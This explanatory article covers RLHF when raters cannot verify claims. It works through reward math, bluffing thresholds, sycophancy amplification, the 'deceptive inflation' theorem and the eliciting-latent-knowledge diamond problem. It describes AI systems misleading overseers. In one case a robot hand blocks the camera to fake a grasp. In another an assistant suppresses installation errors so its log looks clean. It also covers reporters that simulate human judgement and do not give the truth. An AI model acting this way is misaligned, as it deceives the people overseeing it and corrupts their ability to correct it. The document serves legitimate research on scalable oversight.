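# Training AI on human feedback when people cannot check the answer

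## What is training on human feedback, and which claims can its raters not check?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its output. After its first round of training, a language model can only continue text. Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example: given the question "What is the capital of France?", the model may continue with "What is the capital of Germany?" Developers therefore train the model further, partly on judgements of its answers by people called raters. Some raters are paid contractors, and some are ordinary users who click on the reply they prefer.

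RLHF suits goals that nobody can write down as a formula, such as a helpful tone. It assumes that telling a good answer from a bad one is easier than writing a good one, which Lambert counts among the core reasons the method works. This is clearly true for many everyday requests. The assumption fails for uncheckable claims, which are claims the rater cannot verify with the knowledge, evidence and time available. The rater can still say which answer seems better, and the model is trained on that preference.

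### From a comparison to a trained model

The standard method of training on human feedback goes back to InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI described in 2022. As Lambert describes it, developers first train the model on roughly 10,000 examples of instructions with good responses, so that it learns to answer. Then they collect comparisons. A rater sees two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one, often on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", though developers usually reduce this to a choice between the two. They use these choices to train a reward model, typically a copy of the language model with a small added part, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. In the last step, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. No person has to read the answers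 at this stage. InstructGPT used about 33,000 prompts for the comparisons and 31,000 for the last step.

The formula that turns choices into scores comes from Bradley and Terry, who published it in 1952, long before anyone had a language model to train:

P(A over B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

The reward model gives scores r(A) and r(B) to two answers, A and B, to the same prompt. It then predicts the probability that a rater prefers A as P(A over B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)). The sigmoid function, sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where e is the constant 2.718…, converts any number z into a number between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives about 0.73, and a lead of three gives about 0.95. Adding 100 to every score changes none of the predictions, because they depend only on the difference between scores. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters'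 actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) averaged over all the comparisons.

Suppose seven in ten raters prefer answer A to the other answer. The best-fitting lead for A is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, whether A is true or false, because the formula uses only the raters' choices. Lambert points out that the chosen answer need not be correct. Raters only have to prefer it to the other answer shown, and sometimes both are wrong.

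In the last step, a model trained only to maximise its score will drift into text that the reward model overrates, so developers subtract a penalty. The model then maximises its average score minus β times its distance from the starting model. The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ), and developers choose β. A large β keeps the model close to where it began, but the penalty is no larger for a move towards convincing falsehoods than for an equally long move towards the truth.

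RLHF is now only part of this later training. For mathematics and code, developers often reward a model through an automatic check of its answer, and other AI models supply some of the comparisons that people used to make. According to Lambert, the share that AI models supply for the newest models is not public. People are still involved, and OpenAI lists material from users, human trainers and researchers among the training data in its system card for GPT-5.6, the document that accompanies the model's release. If programs take over the questions whose answers they can check, the questions left to judgement will tend to be harder to check.

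### Being right, looking right and scoring well

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) separates three quantities: whether an answer is right, what a rater says about it, and what score it earns in training. In its programming experiment, a program counted as right if it passed every test for its problem, 34 on average. Students with programming experience served as raters and had up to ten minutes to judge each program. A program earned the training reward if it passed the two simplest tests, because raters in a pilot study had written about 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complicated inputs. The experiment used this rule instead of a reward model because there were too few human ratings to train one. A program that works for small numbers but fails for large ones can earn both the reward and the rater's approval and still be wrong.

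The two gaps between these quantities need different fixes. If the reward model overrates an answer that people would reject, showing people the answer exposes the fault. But if people themselves approve a wrong answer, more ratings of the same kind will only confirm it. *Detectability* is a useful word for how likely someone is to catch a false claim, but it is not an established technical term. The research appears under other headings, such as scalable oversight, eliciting latent knowledge and partial observability.

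Early designers of RLHF allowed for random mistakes by raters. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) had contractors compare film clips of simulated robots and video games. The clips lasted one to two seconds, and raters typically took three to five seconds to judge a pair. When fitting the scores, the researchers assumed a 10% chance that a rater had answered at random. They also let raters say that they could not compare two clips, and left those pairs out of the data. Both choices are sensible for tasks like judging a simulated robot's backflip. Random mistakes largely cancel out over many comparisons, but when most raters make the same mistake, the scores treat it as a preference. Leaving out the pairs that raters said they could not compare doesn't remove these shared mistakes, because raters who have been fooled still pick a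 clip.

### Truthful and honest

Being truthful means saying what is true, while being honest means saying what you believe is true, whether or not it is. *Truthful AI* (2021), a paper on standards for what AI systems assert, gives the example of a company spokesperson who tells the public something she believes but other staff know is false. She is honest but not truthful. If she had thought the statement was false and made it anyway, she would have been dishonest, even if it had turned out to be true.

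People disagree about what it means for a language model to "believe" something, so measuring a model's honesty requires a working definition. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's belief as the answer it gives when nothing in the prompt pressures it to lie, provided that its answers to related questions agree. A model is accurate if its belief matches the facts. It lies if it states something other than its belief to get the listener to accept that statement.

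A rater in RLHF can see what a model states but not whether the model believes it. The rater may therefore penalise an honest answer, when the model believes something false, or reward a dishonest one, when the model states something true that it does not believe. Even perfect ratings would measure only truthfulness, so training on them would not necessarily make the model honest.

### Where the problem first showed up

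*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) described the difficulty before RLHF for language models existed, using the example of a robot that cleans offices. The owner wants an office that would still please them after a few hours of careful inspection. Nobody can spend hours on every training example, so the robot learns from a quicker check, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. It can pass that check by sweeping the mess under the rug. The paper called this problem scalable oversight and treated it mainly as a matter of making the best use of limited inspection time, with a few thorough inspections and many quick looks.

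A year later, a real system did something very similar. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post about the work with film clips, describes a simulated robot hand that was trained to grasp a ball. Raters watched through a single camera, and the hand learned to place itself between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Nobody had designed the hand to deceive, and the raters reported what they saw. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which let raters judge depth.

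Since then the emphasis has moved from how long checking takes to whether people are able to do it. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the skills a task needs. A few more hours of inspection may not be enough to check such a system's work.

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) surveys what can go wrong with the method. Casper and colleagues call a problem "tractable" if developers can address it within RLHF and "fundamental" if fully solving it would require a different method, though they describe the line between the two groups as soft. Raters' mistakes from haste or inattention are tractable, and so is partial observability, where the rater sees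 only part of what the model saw or did, as with the robot hand. Among the difficulties of overseeing a model, they count two as fundamental: people judge difficult tasks badly even with full information and plenty of time, and people can be misled.

### Why a rater cannot check

For a developer with a budget, it is useful to sort uncheckable claims a little more finely, by what stands in the rater's way.

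| What stands in the way | Everyday example | Can money or time remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| The rater lacks the expertise | A patient reads that two medicines are safe together | Money can, while there is an expert to hire |
| The rater did not see what the model saw or did | A plumber says the pipe behind the wall is new | Usually, by showing the evidence |
| Checking takes too long | A tenant hears that a 200-page lease has no unusual clauses | For a sample of answers, not for all |
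| Nobody knows yet | A friend says a new café will last ten years | Only waiting or new research can |
| The claim is about the model's own knowledge or reasoning | A witness says "I don't remember" | Not directly |
| There is no agreed standard | Two readers dispute which poem is better | No |

Lack of expertise is the obstacle that money can best overcome today. A company can pay a pharmacist to rate an answer about medicines. Jan Leike, who worked on this problem at OpenAI, describes this practice in the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* and says that at some point there is nobody left to pay for better labels. *Truthful AI* compares the limiting case to a hunter-gatherer who has to assess the claim that birds evolved from dinosaurs. Casper and colleagues do not sort obstacles by whether money can overcome them, and they class difficult tasks as a fundamental problem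 because of how models are likely to develop, although the right specialist could rate the answers to a great many questions now.

It is often easier to give raters missing evidence than missing knowledge. Adding the white lines, for example, took almost no work. Similarly, when a language model reports that it ran some tests, the rater can be given the record of the run. This helps only if the model did not write the record itself, because otherwise the record is just another claim the rater has to check.

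Raters may also lack the time to check an answer. They often earn a fixed sum per example, which Casper and colleagues note rewards cutting corners. They add that a rater who has all the information on screen but no time to read it effectively sees only part of it. Paying for longer checks works for some answers but is impractical across a whole training run. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes an increasingly common solution, handing most of the judging to a cheaper AI model. Such judges will be less accurate than the expensive oversight they replace, and typically weaker than the system they judge. This buys more checks of lower quality, which may be worthwhile for catching rare failures but not subtle errors.

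In practice, these obstacles occur together. A coding model may write a long program that requires skills the rater lacks, depends on files the rater never opened, and takes a day to read. The rater still couldn't check the program if only one of these obstacles were removed.

When nobody knows the answer yet, paying for more ratings produces more opinions but not the answer. Time will show what happens to the café, but a training run that needs its ratings this month cannot wait ten years. Other requests have no standard for a correct answer, although rating them may feel the same. Lambert asked two chatbots for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish and put the results side by side, as a contrast to asking who is president of the United States. More raters would show how tastes differ but would not uncover an error, because neither poem is wrong. Many requests combine both problems,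 for instance when somebody asks whether a tax reform worked and was fair, and the rater judges both questions with a single click on the better answer.

Raters have the most trouble checking claims that a model makes about itself. "I don't know", "I have told you everything I found" and "I got this by adding the two columns" are all about something inside the model. *Truthful AI* calls such claims self-regarding and holds that, without reliable tools for looking inside a system, people can test them only with indirect evidence, such as whether the system otherwise behaves as if they were true. People judge one another's sincerity the same way, and such evidence often isn't enough. Even an expert who can tell that an answer is wrong may not know whether the model that wrote "I'm not sure" was unsure.

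## What does training reward when raters miss a false claim?

A model that is unsure of a claim can state it anyway or write "I don't know". Training makes the response with the higher average reward more common, and the rewards depend on how often raters miss false claims.

### When bluffing pays

Let the claim be true with probability p. If it is false, the rater notices with probability d, the detection rate. An answer that the rater approves earns 1, a false claim that the rater catches costs c, and "I don't know" earns r, which is less than 1. Stating the claim earns 1 unless the claim is false and the rater notices, which happens with probability (1 − p)d. The model then misses out on the 1 and pays c on top. So on average, stating the claim earns

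1 − (1 − p)d(1 + c)

and this beats "I don't know" when

p > 1 − (1 − r) / (d(1 + c)).

Suppose c is 1 and r is 0.3. If raters catch 90% of false claims, stating a claim gives the model a higher expected reward when the claim is more than 61% likely to be true. If they catch half, the threshold falls to 30%, so training favors stating many claims that are probably false. If they catch less than 35%, stating a claim gives a higher expected reward even when it is certain to be false.

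During training, the model produces some confident guesses and some "I don't know" answers, and the learning algorithm reinforces whichever scored better. The model doesn't have to calculate which will score better or have any information about its raters.

A heavier penalty can make up for missed errors, since only the product d(1 + c) matters. If raters catch only one false claim in ten, the penalty must be 17 instead of 1 to keep the threshold at 61%. But developers rarely know d, and it varies from claim to claim. If they also use a penalty of 17 on questions where raters catch 90% of false claims, the model does best to say "I don't know" unless it is 96% sure. Penalties for wrong answers in tests avoid this problem, because d is 1 when there is an answer key.

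Raters can also make the opposite mistake and reject a true claim because it surprises them. Let q be the probability that they do so, with the same penalty c. Stating the claim then earns 1 − (1 + c)(pq + (1 − p)d). With d at 0.9 and q at 0.2, the threshold rises from 61% to 79%. Once q passes 35%, a model earns more by saying "I don't know" even when it is certain that a surprising claim is true. A popular misconception may earn more than either answer. If raters reject the truth 40% of the time and the misconception 10% of the time, the truth earns 0.2, "I don't know" earns 0.3 and the misconception earns 0.8.

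### What the reward model learns

In RLHF, the reward model estimates an answer's score from raters' comparisons instead of using fixed rewards and penalties. Suppose two answers differ only in that one is true and the other false. If raters prefer the true one 90% of the time, the Bradley-Terry formula scores it ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20, higher than the false one. On a claim that is hard to check, raters may prefer the true answer only 55% of the time, which reduces the difference to 0.20.

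Raters also respond to things other than truth. If they prefer a confident tone to a hesitant one 65% of the time, confidence gives an answer an advantage of 0.62 in log-odds. If this effect simply adds to the effect of truth, a hesitant truth still leads a confident falsehood by 1.58 on the easy claim, and raters choose it about 83% of the time. On the hard claim, the falsehood leads by 0.42, and raters choose it about 60% of the time. The percentages are illustrative, but they show that the falsehood can win when raters become worse at telling what is true, even if they like confidence no more than before.

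### Why more ratings don't always help

Some mistakes are random, such as when a rater clicks the wrong button or gives up and guesses. If one judgement in five is a coin flip, a 90% preference for the true answer falls to 82%, and its lead in log-odds falls from 2.20 to 1.52. The true answer is still ahead, and more ratings make the estimate more precise. With 100 comparisons and a 55% preference for the true answer, there is a 13% chance that it wins fewer than half of them. With 10,000 comparisons, that chance is practically zero.

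Suppose that most raters share a misconception, so that only 40% of them pick the true answer. With a hundred comparisons, the true answer will occasionally come out ahead by chance, but with ten thousand, the false answer will almost always lead by about 0.41 in reward.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, apply this difference to raters whose judgement shifts under stressful working conditions. Independent mistakes that average out to zero matter less as the data grow, but a persistent lean in one direction remains, even if every rater works alone. In their example, a lean moves the preference for an answer from 50% to 53%, which gives it a lead of 0.12 in log-odds however many ratings the developer collects. Raters who work in groups under the same conditions may also make correlated mistakes, which reduces the information their ratings provide.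 With a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 raters in groups of 200 provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. These numbers are also illustrative, and they present stress among raters as a hypothesis to test.

Experiments with deliberately corrupted labels confirm that training tolerates random mistakes. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that with a quarter of the labels corrupted at random, a reward model still scored 80% on RewardBench, a standard test on which guessing scores 50%. With entirely random labels it scored 53%. A systematic shift in the ratings also did little harm, as expected, since the differences between answers stay the same if every rater marks every answer one point too high. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) found that systematic bias did more damage than random noise, but in that study only some of the simulated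 raters were biased, so their marks became inconsistent with the others'. A shared error therefore matters when it changes how answers compare, as missing a false claim does by raising the false answer's rating relative to the true one's.

### Which errors get through

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 answers, 700 are right and 300 are wrong. Of the wrong answers, 200 contain errors that raters catch 90% of the time, and the other 100 contain errors that they catch 10% of the time. If the raters approve every right answer, they approve 810 answers in total. Of those, 110 are wrong, including 20 with errors that are easy to catch and 90 with errors that are hard to catch.

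The check reduces the share of wrong answers from 30% to under 14%, but the share of errors that are hard rises from a third to 82%. If equally skilled raters recheck the approved answers, they can expect to find 27 of the 110 remaining errors, or 25%, compared with 63% the first time. Finding few errors in a second check is therefore weak evidence that few remain.

Training moves the model towards the kinds of answer that pass review, so it can concentrate errors where reviewers miss them. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk show that, in the ideal case, a lead of Δ in reward multiplies the odds of one answer over another by e^(Δ/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With β at 0.1, their lead of 0.12 more than triples the odds, and the confident falsehood's lead of 0.42 multiplies them by about 66. If the model started with no preference between the two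 answers, training it on the choices of raters who picked the false one six times in ten would make it write the false one almost every time.

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) tested for this kind of amplification in sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief, for example "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored the answers with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average score.

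They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on questions where the scores favoured agreement, and less sycophantic on the others. Stronger optimisation therefore improves a model's answers wherever the reward favours the truth, as it did on most of the questions.

The experiment doesn't show that raters missed the false claims, since they may have recognized them and still preferred a supportive answer. Some of the preference for supportive answers may also come from the reward models. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models' preferences for surface features such as length and vagueness differ systematically from people's.

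Shapira and colleagues also prove that whether light training increases agreement depends on the average of the log-odds, ln(P/(1 − P)), where P is the share of raters who prefer the agreeing answer in a given pair. It doesn't depend only on how many pairs the agreeing answer wins. If the agreeing answer is false and wins nine pairs out of ten with 55% of raters, but gets only 5% in the tenth, the nine wins contribute 0.20 each and the loss contributes −2.94. The average is slightly negative, so light training favors the true answer. A few obvious falsehoods can therefore outweigh many subtle ones. Under heavy training, however, the highest-scoring answers count for more, and a few falsehoods that raters find very convincing can reverse the result.

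A change in the kind of questions the model gets can also do harm. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits the reward into a true part and a spurious part, such as a style that happened to go with good answers in the raters' data. If the two parts are no longer correlated once the model is in use, optimising hard for the reward can lower the share of acceptable answers, even though the reward predicted acceptability well during training.

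### A rater who sees only part of what happened

The detection rates above were assumptions. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) starts a step earlier, by modelling what the rater sees and infers. In this model, an AI system acts and the rater observes only some of what happens. The rater forms a belief, which assigns a probability to each course of events that could have produced the observation, and works out how good the outcome is on average under that belief. When comparing two observations, the rater tends to pick the one with the higher average, with a probability given by the same sigmoid formula that reward models use.

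This setup idealises the rater, who knows exactly what they want and never tires, and it lets the developer collect unlimited comparisons. Its one flaw is that the learning algorithm assumes the rater saw everything. The algorithm therefore values each course of events by how good it looked to the rater, which trains the system to maximise apparent value instead of true value. The two would coincide if the rater knew precisely how the system behaves and reasoned perfectly about it, which Lang and colleagues call unrealistic. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a study in which real people's preferences did depend on how capable they thought the system was.

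The rater can overestimate the value of what happened or underestimate it. For any policy, meaning any way of behaving, the averages obey a simple identity:

apparent value = true value + overestimation − underestimation.

Lang and colleagues use these quantities to define two ways a policy can fail relative to a reference policy. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if it makes the rater overestimate more and thereby looks better. It shows *overjustification* if it makes the rater underestimate less but is truly worse. They compare overjustification to a doctoral student who meets with an adviser for one hour a week. The student could report on last week's work in fifteen minutes but fills the whole hour with details, which leaves the adviser better informed but leaves no time to plan what comes next.

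Their main theorem applies when no policy both looks best and is truly best. The policy that looks best must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the truly best one. It has the higher apparent value and the lower true value, so by the identity it must involve more overestimation or less underestimation. More overestimation together with a better appearance is deceptive inflation, and less underestimation together with a lower true value is overjustification. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) restates the result as an inequality: a worse policy can look best only if the rater's error favours it by at least as much as it loses in true value.

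The theorem applies only when the same events always produce the same observation. It also covers direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. It doesn't predict how often the policy that looks best will be a bad one, and it doesn't apply when that policy is also the best. A system counts as "deceptive" here if it systematically creates false beliefs because doing so increases its reward, whether or not it intends to deceive.

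In one of the paper's examples, an assistant has to install the drivers for a graphics card and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running computations on such cards. The rater sees only the log. After installing the drivers, the assistant can stop, try to install CUDA normally, or try with a command that suppresses error messages. Installing the drivers scores 1 and installing CUDA scores another 10. A failed attempt scores −5, and hiding the failure subtracts a further k. If the log mentions only the drivers, the rater cannot tell whether the assistant stopped there or hid a failure, and assigns probability h to a hidden failure. With k at 5 and h at 25%, the values are as follows.

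| What the assistant did | What the log contains | True value | Value in the rater's eyes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped after the drivers | Drivers only | 1 | −1.5 |
| Normal attempt, CUDA installed | Drivers and CUDA | 11 | 11 |
| Normal attempt, failed | Drivers and an error | −4 | −4 |
| Errors suppressed, CUDA installed | Drivers and CUDA | 11 | 11 |
| Errors suppressed, failed | Drivers only | −9 | −1.5 |

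If CUDA installs half the time, the normal attempt is worth 3.5 on average, and the rater values it at 3.5 too. Suppressing errors is worth only 1 but looks like 4.75 to the rater, so training favours it, which is an example of deceptive inflation. In general, a hidden failure looks better than a visible one when h is below 5/(5 + k). With k at 5, the rater must suspect a cover-up behind more than half of these logs before the assistant earns a higher rating by leaving errors visible.

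Making raters more suspicious doesn't solve the problem. Suppose CUDA has only a 20% chance of installing, so the best choice is to stop after installing the drivers, which is worth 1. A rater who puts h at 75% will value the resulting log at −6.5. A normal attempt to install CUDA now looks best, though it will probably fail and is worth −1 on average. The assistant therefore takes a bad gamble to show that it isn't hiding anything, which is called overjustification. Lang and colleagues show that when the chance of success is above zero but below a third, no level of suspicion leads ordinary RLHF to the best policy.

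In simulations with an artificial rater, the assistant began to suppress errors at exactly the threshold given by the formula. The simulated world has only seven states, so this result confirms the algebra but is weak evidence of how often language models suppress errors.

### What the ratings leave open

Ratings may not show what the rater wants, even if the learning algorithm accounts for what the rater saw and believed instead of assuming that the rater saw everything. Lang and colleagues find that this problem can remain under ideal conditions, where the rater's beliefs are known exactly and comparisons are unlimited.

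In the installation example, a successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors. The rater's choices therefore reveal only the average value of the two outcomes, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each one is. Suppose the rater thinks they are equally likely and treats the log as worth 11. The choices are then consistent with valuing both outcomes at 11. They are equally consistent with valuing success with suppressed errors at 1,011 and success without suppression at −989. An algorithm that settled on the second pair of values would train the assistant to suppress errors, and more ratings of the same kind could not correct it.

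In general, the ratings determine the values up to a constant and up to what Lang and colleagues call the *ambiguity*. This is the set of changes to the values that could come from assigning rewards to individual states and that leave the rater's average the same for every possible observation. Sometimes the set contains only the zero change. The ratings then determine what the rater wants, and small mistakes about the rater's beliefs lead to only small mistakes about the values. Where ambiguity remains, taking the rater's beliefs into account can backfire. In one example constructed in the paper, some of the values that fit the ratings lead to worse policies than ordinary RLHF does.

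In four small simulated settings, Lang and colleagues compared ordinary RLHF with a version that accounts for the rater's beliefs. Ordinary RLHF failed to find the best policy in any of them. The modified version found it in three, though they attributed one of these successes to luck because their theory predicted that ambiguity would remain.

Real raters are harder to model than the artificial one Lang and colleagues use. No real person assigns probabilities to complete histories of a computer's state. Lang and colleagues also make the common assumption that a single fixed number can describe how reliably people choose what they value more. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) disputes this, arguing that real feedback deviates in structured ways that depend on context. Lang and colleagues accept that their rater is idealised. They plausibly expect real raters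 to cause problems at least as bad, but they don't prove it.

### Modelling what the rater believed

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, model raters' beliefs about features, such as whether a program is valid, instead of their beliefs about whole histories. They also extend the theory to raters who see everything but fail to understand it. They treat a rating as a judgment of what the rater thought had happened. When OpenAI's raters approved of the robot hand that only seemed to grasp the ball, their approval was good evidence that they liked grasping. A developer who knew what the raters believed could have used their approval to reward real grasping.

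In the paper's code example, four features of a program matter: whether it has a security vulnerability, has a syntax error, is simple, and is valid. The rater scores four programs and misses a vulnerability in one of them. Because the rater never believes that any of the programs has a vulnerability, the scores contain no information about how bad vulnerabilities are and could even have come from a rater who likes them.

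The remedy is to add a fifth program, with a vulnerability that the rater does notice. Suppose the rater gives this program −3 and gives 5 to the one with the missed vulnerability, believing it to be merely valid. To the rater, the two programs differ only in the vulnerability, so a vulnerability must lower the score by 8. The developer can now correct the score of 5 to −3, even though the rater still hasn't noticed the vulnerability in that program.

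This result is attractive because raters need to catch only some errors of each kind, though the developer has to know when they did. More exactly, the ambiguity disappears if every combination of features that can occur is a weighted sum of combinations that the rater has ever believed to be present. When this condition isn't met, other knowledge of what people value can sometimes resolve the ambiguity.

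But the method assumes that the developer has a complete list of the features that matter and that the values of those features add up. The developer must also know which features each program really has and which ones the rater believed it had. For the program that got a 5, the developer would have to know about the vulnerability that the rater missed. A developer who could reliably find such flaws could just tell the rater about them, or penalise the flaws directly.

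Lang and Forré acknowledge that nobody can write down such a model exactly, but prove that a looser one is enough if it can represent everything the true one can and leaves no ambiguity. They suggest taking the true features from the internals of a very capable AI model. To model the rater's beliefs, they suggest prompting the same model to think like a typical human evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version in the hope that it has the same blind spots as people. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal, and the paper reports no experiments. An AI model that imitates what people say may not represent the world internally as they do, and an earlier version may not miss the same things people miss.

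Li and colleagues similarly object that the earlier approach of Lang and colleagues requires somebody to specify the possible beliefs by hand, and that such a list doesn't carry over to open-ended work in ordinary language. Using an AI model in place of the list is an attempt to get around this, but raters would still need to notice each kind of flaw at least occasionally. If they spot a certain kind of vulnerability in one program out of a hundred, their rating of that program may be enough to work out how much they mind it. Their ratings can't reveal this if they never spot the vulnerability.

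## If every label is correct where people can check, will the model be honest where they cannot?

Suppose a developer tries to avoid raters' mistakes rather than correct for them, by training the model only on questions that raters can answer with certainty. Every label is then correct. But in use, the model will also get questions that nobody could have labelled, and the correct labels don't guarantee that it will answer those honestly.

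### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) sets out the problem with a story about a diamond in a vault. An AI system operates the vault's sensors and machinery in ways too complicated for the owner to follow. The system relies on a predictor, a model that takes the camera's current picture and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. The owner can't judge the actions but can judge the predicted video, so the system searches for actions that lead to a video the owner likes. Protecting the diamond can produce such a video, but so can swapping it for a fake or tampering with the camera.

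If a thief hangs a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, the predictor has to take the picture into account to predict that the video will still show a diamond. It therefore contains information about the theft that the video leaves out. Christiano and colleagues call this information latent knowledge. They imagine adding a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal computations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training the reporter to give answers that reflect the predictor's latent knowledge.

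The obvious approach is to train the reporter on easy cases. A weak AI operates the vault, people can follow everything it does, and any tampering is blatant. Two very different reporters would then get every answer right. An honest reporter looks up what the predictor has worked out about the diamond and puts it into human terms. An evaluation simulator works out what a person would conclude from the actions and the video, and gives that as its answer. (The original names are "direct translator" and "human simulator".)

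| What happens | In the training data? | Honest reporter: is the diamond there? | Evaluation simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | Yes | No | No |
| A thief covers the lens with a coat and takes it | Yes | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a perfect picture of the room | No | No | Yes |

The owner needs the reporter only for cases like the last one.

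### Why more labels of the same kind don't help

Training doesn't literally calculate odds, but treating it as if it did shows what a label can do. Start with some odds that training will produce the honest reporter and not the evaluation simulator. Each label changes them as follows:

new odds = old odds × P(label given the honest reporter) / P(label given the evaluation simulator)

Here P is the probability that a reporter of that kind would give the answer on the label. Whenever people judge a case correctly, the two reporters give the same answer, so the fraction is 1 and the odds between them don't change, no matter how many such labels there are. The labels do rule out many other reporters, such as one that mixes up diamonds and glass.

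Labels that contain a predictable human mistake make the problem worse, because they favour the evaluation simulator over the honest reporter. Suppose each kind of reporter departs from its described behaviour in 1% of cases. Where people reliably make a mistake, the simulator then gives the mistaken answer 99% of the time and the honest reporter gives it 1% of the time. Three labels with such mistakes shift the odds towards the simulator by a factor of about 970,000. By the same arithmetic, a few correct labels on cases that would fool a person would strongly favour the honest reporter.

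One of Christiano and colleagues' proposals for getting such labels is to have a person operate the vault by hand, try to fool the people watching, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could think of, and the operator exploits number 9. An onlooker thinks of numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that all is well. A reporter that simulates the onlooker would give the same wrong answer and lose reward.

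The counterexample is a reporter that simulates a more thorough onlooker who checks all hundred weaknesses. This reporter catches everything the operator can devise and scores as well as the honest one. It still fails if the AI system later corrupts the camera's memory through some property of transistors that nobody knows about. If AI assistants taught the operator new science, the simulator would have to meet a higher standard. But teaching people everything the predictor has learned might take far more computation than training the predictor did, and the simulator only has to match what people have been taught so far.

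Another proposal keeps the same labels but penalises complicated reporters. An evaluation simulator has to model how a person reasons about the whole scene, while an honest reporter only has to translate a few concepts, so the honest one looks simpler. This can fail with a bigger predictor, because the translation grows while the model of a person stays the same size. If the predictor tracks individual atoms, the rule that turns atoms into "a diamond is in the room" could become longer than a description of how a person would judge the video. Christiano and colleagues saw more hope in penalising computing time, because an honest reporter can reuse work the predictor has already done. They could not rule out that, with some set of training questions, the honest reporter would need less computing time than the simulator.

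In early 2022 their research nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, offered prizes for better ideas. *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and $274,000 in awards. One winning idea was to penalise reporters whose answers change abruptly between similar situations. For example, a thief could put up the fake picture in one second, then half a second in the next theft, then a quarter, until it goes up between two frames of the video. The thefts hardly differ, and an honest reporter gives the answer "the diamond is gone" every time. An evaluation simulator gives the same answer until the fake goes up too quickly to see, then suddenly switches. However, it is difficult to specify which situations count as similar. If the predictor represents the world in sentences, adding the word "not" barely alters a sentence but can reverse its meaning, so an honest reporter's answers would change abruptly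 too.

A proposal fails if anyone can describe one plausible predictor that defeats it, however unlikely that predictor is. These counterexamples therefore show that none of the fixes is guaranteed to work, but they give little evidence of how often a fix would work on a real system. Christiano and colleagues didn't regard the problem as hopeless, and Christiano put the chance that a solution for the worst case exists at perhaps 50%.

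### What it means to be truthful or honest, in symbols

Five years later, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) expressed the story mathematically using causal influence diagrams. These are networks of variables with arrows that show which variables affect which. Some variables describe the world, one is the agent's decision, and one is the reward. An arrow from a variable to the decision means that the agent sees that variable before it acts.

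In their main example, a model judges whether pieces of code are correct. Y is the truth, either "correct" or "incorrect", and D is the model's answer. A human engineer examines the same code and gives a verdict, E. The reward is 1 if D matches E and 0 otherwise. In training, the code is simple enough for the engineer to see whether it works. Later, the model gets code with subtle faults that the engineer cannot detect. There is then no arrow from Y to E, so the reward can no longer depend directly on the truth.

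The definitions need two versions of the diagram, one for how the world is and one for how the agent represents it. Let i be the information the agent has when it answers. An answer a is truthful if

Y = a

and honest if, for every other possible answer b,

P_agent(Y = a given i) ≥ P_agent(Y = b given i).

An honest answer is thus the agent's best guess. This standard is lenient about uncertainty. A model that thinks a program is 51% likely to work and simply says "correct" counts as honest, though many people would want to know how unsure it was.

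An honest answer can be false because whoever gives it lacks information or has a faulty picture of the world. For example, a football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time may follow them when they are wrong, for lack of better information. A referee with a faulty picture of the world may overrule perfect linesmen, believing they were bribed.

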